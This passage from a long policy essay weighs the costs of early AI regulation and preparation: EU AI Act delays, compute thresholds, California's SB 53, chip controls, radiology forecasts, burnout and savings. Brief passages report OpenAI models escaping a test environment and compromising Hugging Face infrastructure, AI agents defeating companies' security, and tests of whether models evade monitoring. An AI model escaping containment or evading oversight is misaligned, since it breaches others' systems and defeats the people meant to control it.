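The Act sets its high-risk requirements in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. But the standards did not exist when the EU adopted the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by spring 2025, over a year before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. The bodies missed that date, so companies had a deadline without knowing what would count as compliance.

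Estimates of the cost of compliance differ widely. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put it at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, calculated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It took the Commission's background study, which found that compliance could add as much as 17% to the cost of a system, and applied that figure to AI investment generally. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that the 17% was for companies not already doing any of the required work, and that only 5 to 15% of systems would count as high-risk. If 10% did, the think tank's method would give about €3 billion.

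All of these figures are forecasts, and nobody can compare them with what companies actually pay because the high-risk duties haven't begun. An average also doesn't show which companies bear the largest burden. The background study estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up, which is trivial for Google but could keep a ten-person firm from entering the market.

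In June 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which changed some of the Act's dates but not others. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

| Part of the Act | Date before the amendment | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
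| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies try out AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Ban on AI tools that make non-consensual sexual images | No such ban | December 2026 |

According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), besides moving dates, the amendment exempts machinery from the direct application of the Act and lets the Commission limit the Act's application where rules for products such as toys or lifts already contain similar requirements. It also shortened the grace period for marking AI-generated content, which ended on 2 December 2026.

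Parliament presents the delay as a correction that prevents legal uncertainty and keeps the law's main provisions. Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights had attacked the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of people's rights. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only gives Brussels more time.

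The change to the timetable seems more like a correction than a retreat, since it made little sense to enforce rules before the standards explaining them were finished. But a job applicant whom a biased program rejects in 2027 will reasonably see it as a retreat. Raposo's complaint is also partly fair, because a sixteen-month delay doesn't ease a requirement that is excessive. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, or on a fixed final date at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan around, but companies could face the same problem in late 2027 if the standards slip again.

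The member states approved the delay on 29 June, five weeks before the first high-risk duties would have applied. A company that had prepared on time spent money well over a year before its slower competitors need to. If this happens often, companies will learn to ignore deadlines until the last minute, and regulators will lose credibility, much as forecasters do when they keep changing their dates.

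The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models were already in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. The part of the Act that looked most speculative when legislators added it was in use little more than two years after adoption, while the ordinary rules about hiring software still lacked standards.

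### Thresholds of computing power

To single out the most powerful models for regulation, several lawmakers have used compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure.

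There were good reasons to base the thresholds on training compute. Models trained with more compute had generally been more capable, and Epoch AI, a research group, still considers compute a useful proxy for capability. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. High thresholds spare small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. When the thresholds were set, 10^25 operations was roughly what outsiders thought OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and no known model had used 10^26.

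The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small models outperform older, larger ones, and developers can improve a model after training or let it compute for longer when it answers.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this. They think regulators should use a compute threshold only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would help decide which safeguards the model needs. They also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds on similar grounds,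 adding that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well.

This defence is strong when the filter catches too much, because the closer look can clear a harmless model, but it is weaker when the filter misses a model, which then gets no closer look.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This is the clearest evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 misses important models. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and considers compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

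The practical effect depends on whether a law attaches to a model or to a developer.

| | EU AI Act | Biden's executive order | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| What crosses it | A model | A model, on which its developer had to report | A model, which makes its developer a "frontier developer" |
| Who can change it | The Commission | The commerce secretary | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
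| Present state | In force | Revoked in January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a single model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. Anthropic probably remains covered. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold.

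But some of the law's duties apply to each model separately. According to the National Law Review, one of them requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Most of the Claude models of 2026 seem to fall outside that duty. And if a new company reached the same capability without ever crossing 10^26, the law wouldn't apply to it at all.

The EU is better placed because its threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model below it if other evidence suggests the model is just as powerful as those above it. This authority imposes little burden while it isn't needed, and it lets the Commission act without waiting for the threshold to change.

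A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more unremarkable models while missing some capable ones. The paper assumes that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 16 months, so a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need only about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026. Developers also spend more on their largest training runs each year, which pushes more models over the threshold. Raising the threshold would miss more of the capable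 models, and lowering it would cover more of the unremarkable ones.

Kumar and Manning consider a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, but an efficient model could still fall below it. A developer also might not know before training whether a competitor's larger run would raise the threshold.

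That uncertainty matters in California, where the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider when it advises on the law's definitions. Under these criteria, developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, and outsiders should be able to check. Compute has proved harder for outsiders to check than people assumed. The commenter who guessed at the compute used for Anthropic's largest models had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for a family of smaller ones, and lowered that estimate only because the company had published its statement.

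Other single-number measures have similar faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training stages. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. According to figures reported by Radar Digital, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Anthropic would instead combine tests of what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much it contributes to building its successors.

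Those tests would measure the danger much better than a count of operations, but they need people who can run them. A government without testers can still read a compute figure off a form. This is the best argument for having adopted compute thresholds early, and also for not relying on them once a government has testers.

The disclosure may matter most to plans that go beyond disclosure rules, such as proposed international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. In a post, backslashN calls it really bad news for those agreements. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, a secret project could use a cluster too small to be monitored. The commenter replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and that the largest models may still need a lot.

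### California's second attempt and Colorado's first

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

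Newsom then asked a group of researchers to write a policy framework, which they published in June 2025. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, they considered fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad. They wanted regulators to look also at what a model can do, where people use it and how it behaves in adversarial tests. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, rewrote SB 53 around their recommendations, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that July. The legislature still kept the fixed threshold in the bill, which Newsom signed in September.

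SB 53 consists almost entirely of process requirements. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for the framework. Ziosi and colleagues see this as a response to the evidence dilemma, since the law makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Winshell (2025) is more critical, writing in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill and led to the removal of safety and liability provisions.

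Within a year, several of those who had shaped this compromise wanted stronger safeguards. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked the state to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Newsom signed a law that lets the state certify independent organisations to check AI models. He also issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) that month, which cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and cases of AI agents defeating companies' security. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

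The resulting recommendations came out in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state safety standards, mandatory outside testing, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The legislature has yet to act on these proposals, which together go further than SB 1047 did.

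The main argument that the veto of SB 1047 wasted two years is that it delayed the auditing of frontier models. Under the bill, auditors would have started in 2026. They would have made the mistakes expected of a new profession, but they would now have some experience, whereas California is only starting to decide who may do this work. However, SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold, so it too would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026, and no one knows whether its safety plans would have prevented that year's incidents.

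Waiting did lead to a law that the governor would sign and that other states were willing to copy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed similar transparency and incident-reporting rules. On balance, the veto looks like a reasonable decision that turned out to have somewhat serious downsides. It would look much worse if one of the incidents of 2026 had been a catastrophe, and in September 2024 Newsom couldn't have been sure that none would be.

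Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed an AI bill in 2024 despite having doubts about it. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. Polis asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree how, and in August 2025 they postponed the law to the end of June 2026.

In the fifteen months after the signing, Colorado's companies faced an approaching deadline for rules that the governor himself wanted to change. In roughly the same time, California went from a veto to a bill, SB 53, that was nearly ready to sign. The difference is partly luck and partly subject matter. Colorado's law covered any business that used AI to make important decisions, while SB 53 affects only a handful of rich developers, who are easier to consult and have plenty of lawyers. Colorado's law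 was about ordinary discrimination, so its troubles are weak evidence about preparing for transformative AI, but they do illustrate the risk of passing a law in the hope of fixing it before it takes effect.

### Chip export controls as a bet on the date

Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The value of these controls depends on AI timelines far more directly than that of the EU AI Act does. If transformative AI arrives soon, China will have fewer chips when it comes, but if it arrives late, the controls may have backfired by strengthening China's own chip industry, as Ord fears.

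Ord adds in his Forethought essay that White House officials considered this danger while drafting the controls, but had shorter timelines in mind. They seem to have expected the harm to come too late to matter.

A simple calculation shows how much they were relying on that date. Suppose the controls bring a gain of G if transformative AI arrives within five years, and a loss of H if it arrives later. With Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival by then, the controls are worthwhile only if 0.2 × G is greater than 0.8 × H, so the gain has to be more than four times the loss. If the chance is 50%, the gain only has to be larger than the loss. Officials can reduce the risk by reviewing the controls regularly, but only partly, because they can lift a restriction in a day but the Chinese factories built because of it will remain.

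Events since 2022 fit both the hopes and the fears about the American ban on selling advanced chips to China. In 2023 Huawei, a Chinese technology company under American sanctions, released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, which surprised many people in Washington. But the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, said in 2024 that the ban was a bigger problem for the company than money. Both can be true, because a shortage hurts Chinese companies now and encourages domestic production later.

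It is also hard to tell how much of that production the controls caused. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022 and would have continued anyway. Only the extra progress that the controls provoked should count as a loss. If that progress is small, Ord's argument is much weaker, even on a long timeline.

### Early laws and badly drafted laws

The failure of an AI law should count as a cost of acting too soon only if lawmakers could not have avoided it with what they knew at the time. Critics of early regulation tend to count every failure, but if lawmakers could have avoided one, the problem was the drafting, and a later law might have repeated it.

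The EU's problem with missing standards came from how legislators wrote the AI Act rather than when they passed it. Everyone knew in 2024 that the standards didn't exist, and legislators could have made the duties take effect a year after the standards were published. The same mistake is possible in a law about any technology, including bridges. Europe's dispute over compliance costs also has little to do with when the law passed, because it is mostly about how many companies the law should cover.

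What happened to the 10^26 threshold is closer to a real cost of acting early. Nobody in 2023 could have known how quickly efficiency would improve, and a legislature that waited until 2027 would choose a better number. But people did know that any number would go out of date. The EU gave its Commission the power to adjust the threshold and to designate models below it, while California's legislature kept the decision for itself. Much of the damage from Kaplan's disclosure therefore came, again, from how the law was drafted. The option value in the timing models is at least as much a reason to pass a law that can be adjusted quickly as it is a reason to pass no law yet.

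Chip controls are the clearest example of a policy that can lose value because of timing alone. However well officials had drafted them, they would become less useful, and perhaps harmful, if transformative AI took long enough to arrive.

The United States, the EU, Colorado and California have not so far been stuck with early AI rules they wanted to abandon, which is the usual fear about premature regulation. Governments have more often revoked or delayed their early rules. A new president revoked Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued, which ended companies' duty to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The federal government then had so little in place that it improvised controls on individual models in June 2026. The EU and Colorado delayed their high-risk rules before they took effect. California is adding to its law.

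This record covers only about three years, and lock-in may take longer. The auditors, consultants and compliance departments that grow up around a law have reasons to defend it, but there hasn't yet been time for many to grow up around the EU's high-risk rules. Delay is also an easy correction, since few of the companies that have to comply object to it. Removing an excessive duty, or extending a rule to a model it misses, takes more agreement.

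The best candidate for lock-in is the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order. The order was revoked almost two years ago, but California legislators carried the threshold into SB 1047 and then into SB 53, even though the state's own experts had advised against relying on a fixed figure. California will soon have an opportunity to change it. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the Department of Technology's first advice on the definitions, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure.

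## Effects on careers, wellbeing, funding and public attention

A student who turned down a career because of an AI forecast can't easily go back to it ten years later, whereas legislators can postpone a law, as the EU did. Individuals and charities also prepare early for AI, and usually nobody records what they gave up. Radiology is an exception because hospitals and training programmes count training places, applicants and vacancies every year.

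### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In remarks quoted by The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, but said there were already plenty of radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that Bengio was also on stage and that nobody objected.

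The ten years ended in 2026, and hospitals are short of radiologists. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts average pay in 2025 at $571,000. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found 32% fewer consultant radiologists than the country needs.

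Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the prediction has held up better. Works in Progress accepts that AI models beat people on the standard tests. But the advice also depended on hospitals being able to replace radiologists with software that did well on tests, and on the number of scans not growing much. In Britain, demand for complex imaging grew by 9% in a year while the workforce grew by 4.3%, and only one department in five said that AI had reduced its workload. People who prepare for transformative AI can make the same mistake by forecasting an ability correctly and then assuming they know what its effects will be.

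If American programmes had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would have done a lot of damage. The Association of Program Directors in Radiology reports that training places have grown by 12% since 2018, which implies that there were about 1,080 then. If the programmes had closed for five years, the country would have trained more than 5,000 fewer radiologists. Reopening them wouldn't have helped quickly, because a new doctor needs about five more years of training to become a radiologist. If Hinton had been right and the programmes had stayed open, several thousand doctors would have trained for a job that no longer existed. That would also have been a serious loss, but they could have moved to another specialty.

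### Students who said they were deterred

Some medical students may have listened to Hinton even though the programmes ignored him. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of students at 19 British medical schools and describes an earlier Canadian survey. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* covers students in São Paulo, and *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology* covers students in Thailand.

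| Country | Students surveyed | What they said about AI and radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 484 | 49% were less likely to consider it as a career |
| Canada | 322 | AI discouraged one in six of those interested in it from applying |
| Brazil | 101 | 11 of the 26 who had considered it had dropped the idea because of AI |
| Thailand | About 350 | About 28% were less likely to consider it as a career |

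The British figure includes students who were never going to be radiologists. In São Paulo, three-quarters of the students had never considered the specialty. A student who always wanted to be a surgeon can truthfully agree that AI makes her less likely to choose radiology, without changing her career plans. Sit and colleagues also recruited partly through social media, so students with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to answer.

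The 45 British students who had received some teaching about AI were less put off radiology than the rest. The teaching may have reassured them, but Sit and colleagues point out that students who already wanted to be radiologists may have been keener to learn about AI.

Application records are a better guide to what students did. *Diversity in radiology* reports that the number of applicants to American diagnostic programmes was lowest in 2019, at 2,274, and reached 2,577 two years later. The low point fits the idea that talk of AI put people off in the late 2010s, but it was only 12% below the peak and didn't last. If half of the likely applicants had given up, the fall would have been much larger, unless other students had replaced them. The resident who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of the predictions. So some people followed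 the advice, though probably far fewer than said they might.

Even those few may not have reduced the number of radiologists. American programmes have many more applicants than places, so if one student gives up, another usually gets the place. *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, attributes the shortage to early retirements, an ageing population that needs more scans, and too few federally funded training places, despite record interest from students. In Britain, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, which was not caused by students being frightened off. The forecast did little harm mainly because the people who controlled the training places didn't act on it.

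Interest has recently fallen again. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that American programmes offered 5% more radiology places than a year earlier, while the pool of applicants shrank. APDR counted 2,032 applicants for diagnostic programmes, 15.5% fewer than in 2023. Strong competition may have put students off at first. One estimate in Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) is that only 67% of applicants got a place in 2023. By 2025 the figure was 81%, yet the number of applicants kept falling. The new generation of AI is a plausible reason, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, but the counts don't show why fewer people applied.

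These students could turn out to be right. *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) answers yes, citing an American College of Radiology projection that the workforce will grow steadily until 2055. That is a bold forecast too, since Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. A student who starts medical school now won't finish training as a radiologist until the late 2030s. Hinton's error is good evidence that hospitals change more slowly than computer scientists expect, but not that they will never change.

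Claims that AI is driving students out of other courses need to be tested by comparing what students say they will do with enrolment. It also matters whether students can reverse their decision. A student who takes a year's leave from university to work on AI safety can usually return if transformative AI doesn't arrive when forecast, and so loses a year, but one who never applied to medical school because of the forecast has given up much more.

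### Burnout

In June 2026, Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers, interviewed Spencer Greenberg. Greenberg founded Clearer Thinking, a company that makes psychological tools. His team had surveyed people who worked on existential risk, animal welfare and similar problems, and between 60 and 110 of them answered each question.

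Most respondents found the work psychologically hard. The median respondent chose six difficulties from a list. The most common was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by fear of not being good enough (60%), some experience of burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety (54%). About half said these problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

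These figures don't measure how common burnout is among people who work on AI safety. Clearer Thinking recruited through an open call for people to describe the psychological challenges of their work, so the survey has no response rate, and people who were struggling had more reason to take part. The call also invited people working on climate change, global health and nuclear safety, as well as AI. The 45% is the share considering leaving, so it doesn't measure turnover.

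The survey also doesn't isolate the effect of short timelines. Someone who campaigns against factory farming may feel just as guilty about taking a weekend off, without believing that AI will transform the world by 2028. Trouble switching off and imposter syndrome are common among ambitious young people in many jobs. To measure the effect of timelines, researchers would need to ask people when they expect transformative AI and compare those who do similar work but give different dates. With 80 respondents split into two equal groups, burnout rates would have to differ by about 22 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

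The therapists Rodriguez consulted describe a pattern that resembles the worry about timelines. Their clients are often excited when they first take up these problems, then fall into a constant low-grade state of emergency in which they keep checking the news and feel they can't slow down. Greenberg argues in Rodriguez's episode summary that fear prepares people for short bursts of action but harms their judgement, rest and work if it lasts. He compares people in this state to athletes, who would injure themselves if they trained at full effort every day.

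How hard it makes sense to work depends on when transformative AI arrives. As a rough example, suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week for two years, burns out and does nothing in the third year, while another works 45 hours a week throughout. The second catches up after about two years and eight months. Working 60-hour weeks makes sense only for someone fairly sure the important work will be over by then. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later and then earlier again within about a year, so anyone who had planned a period of long hours around it would have had to revise the plan twice. Nobody seems to have measured how repeated changes in the expected date affect people in this field.

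Acting early can also make people feel better. Some of Greenberg's respondents said they became less anxious once they began concrete work. People who already believe that AI may soon kill everyone are unlikely to be calm if they stay in an unrelated job. If they burn out at an AI safety organisation, that is a cost of early preparation only to the extent that they would have been better off elsewhere.

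### Retirement savings

Some people also plan their own finances around an early date. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reported in August 2025 that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar explanation, adding that if people do survive, he expects machines to do everything. Both lead organisations that warn about AI, so their examples don't show that such decisions are common, even among people who share their fears.

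To estimate the cost of being wrong, suppose a woman would normally save $10,000 a year from age 30 to 65, but saves nothing until she is 40 because she expects transformative AI soon. The amounts below are in today's money.

| Yearly return after inflation | Savings at 65 if she never stops | Savings at 65 if she skips ten years | Yearly saving from 40 needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $605,000 | $365,000 | $16,600 |
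| 5% | $903,000 | $477,000 | $18,900 |
| 7% | $1,382,000 | $632,000 | $21,900 |

At a 5% return, skipping the first ten of her 35 years of contributions cuts her savings by almost half, because the earliest contributions have the longest time to grow. In exchange, she has $100,000 to spend in her thirties. But many American employers contribute only if the employee saves. If her employer would have added 50 cents to each dollar she saved, she also loses contributions that would have grown to about $213,000, with nothing in return.

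Saving can be worthwhile even for someone who expects transformative AI soon. At a 5% annual return, a dollar saved at 30 becomes $5.52 at 65. If there is a 50% chance that the money will be useless by then, its expected value is still $2.76. It falls below a dollar only if that chance exceeds 82%. Someone who would much rather have the dollar now should stop saving at a lower probability, but most people need savings more when they are 65 and have no wage.

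The 82% also has to be the chance that savings become useless, rather than the chance that transformative AI arrives. Savings would be useless if AI killed her or made everything so cheap that she didn't need them. But AI could also take her job and leave investments as her only income, and then she would badly regret having none. Soares's reason for not saving is consistent if he is confident that everyone will die. Expecting machines to do all the work is a weaker reason, because their owners may not share the output.

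Delaying children may be a more serious mistake than saving too little for retirement, because a woman who postpones having a child at 33 may be unable to have one at 43, when she could still increase her pension contributions. Rodriguez mentions that some people who work on risks from AI are deciding whether to have children soon, later or not at all, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. It is unknown how many people have delayed or decided against having children because of AI, and some who cite AI would have delayed anyway.

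### Moving people and money to AI

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours committed its own resources to preparing for AGI to arrive early. It had previously compared many of the world's problems and advised people about several of them. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organization would put its new effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go safely, while keeping its existing articles online. Its main reasons were that the risks are large and few people are working on them. The organization's review of 2023 to mid-2025 confirms the narrower focus.

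80,000 Hours gave different dates in two versions of the announcement. It wrote on its website that it was plausible that companies would develop AGI within the next decade, and on the Effective Altruism Forum that this was plausible by 2030. A student choosing a PhD might reasonably plan differently for five years than for ten. If 2031 begins without AGI, readers of the Forum version may think the charity was wrong, though a claim that something is plausible is hard to refute.

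A forum user called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours promise to return to a broader focus if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a stated test by 2030. Neustadt and Fineberg thought every emergency programme should answer a similar question before it begins. The user didn't specify the amounts or the test, and choosing them would be the difficult part. A fall in investment might mean that AGI was far away, or only that investors had run out of patience. Still, a charity that names its conditions in advance will find it harder to explain away a failed forecast, and people who care about other problems would know when to expect its help again.

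Critics also object to the narrowing itself. One argued that comparing causes was the core of 80,000 Hours' work, and that it was now in effect telling people that the comparison was finished and the answer was AI. Arden Koehler replied for the organisation that people who want to do good have always had to choose some intermediate goal. This fairly answers the charge that 80,000 Hours has stopped caring about doing the most good. But a charity that aims only at AI will find it harder to notice when another problem has become more important, because fewer of its staff will be studying other problems.

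Moving money or people to AI takes them away from other work. Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000, and a donor moves $10 million from it to AI safety. About 2,000 people will die who would otherwise have lived. If the donor returns to global health in 2035, the charity can save other people then, though perhaps fewer, because charities tend to use the cheapest ways of saving lives first.

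In the donor's favor, $10 million would need to lower the chance of human extinction by only one in four million to save as many lives on average, counting just the eight billion people now alive. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the donor has to judge whether the project is likely to work and whether it might do harm. It would be a mistake to fund an AI project merely because the required reduction in risk is tiny.

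Supporters of the shift reply, with some justification, that AI safety remains a very small field beside AI development. If safety work had a budget of $200 million a year and wasted all of it, the loss would be 1% of the roughly $20 billion in yearly revenue that OpenAI alone had reached by the end of 2025. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, extra work is also worth more in a small field than in a large one, which is a reason to expect one more good researcher to help, provided there is useful work to do. But the field's small size doesn't reduce the value of what that researcher would have done elsewhere, or the number of malaria deaths that the money could have prevented.

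How much people lose by moving into AI work too early depends heavily on what they can do afterwards. An economist who spends three years studying how governments should test AI learns things about regulation that will be useful in other fields, while someone who spends the same time on safeguards for one type of model may have to start again when the technology changes. Advice to work on AI is therefore much less risky if it steers people with long careers ahead of them towards skills they can use whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2045.

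### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many critics think the largest cost of early warnings is that they draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to that editorial, notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

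*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

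Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently reduce their worry about present harms, and in the first experiment it raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

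In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence is against a large distraction effect, but a small one is still possible.

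The experiments also measured concern about risks rather than attention to them. A participant can rate every danger as very serious without giving anything up, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction has one month less for biased hiring software. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks or sign a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but their published article concentrates on the ratings. When the University of Zurich announced the study, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

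*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against a simple story about individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, and to regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. A government office as overloaded as the one Clark describes would face such a trade-off.

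Critics who say a warning distracted an institution need to show more than that the warning came first. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction drew investment into AI, which then worsened present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people more worried about extinction. It adds that rules aimed at present harms may also reduce existential risk, so legislators don't always have to choose between the two. For example, requiring companies to report incidents can reveal both discrimination and loss of control.

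Warnings about extinction may be too weak to divert much public attention from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings haven't produced sustained public action, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Evidence they cite, and their own test of messages on 1,063 people, suggest that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the warnings divert little attention but also achieve little. Campaigners who want early preparation might then do better to talk about present harms, which their critics would also prefer.

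Specialists don't seem fixated on extinction either. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries and concluded that the existential threat wasn't what worried them most about AI. This doesn't contradict the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, in which many researchers thought extinction a real possibility, because researchers can believe that and still worry more about other problems.

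Laws are some evidence of where institutions have put their attention, and the evidence from Europe is mixed. The EU's 2026 amendment delayed the rules on hiring software but not the duties for makers of general-purpose models, which suggests that present harms got lower priority, though missing standards explain much of the delay. The same amendment also banned AI tools that make non-consensual sexual images, which were already harming people.

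## Evidence on the costs of preparing late

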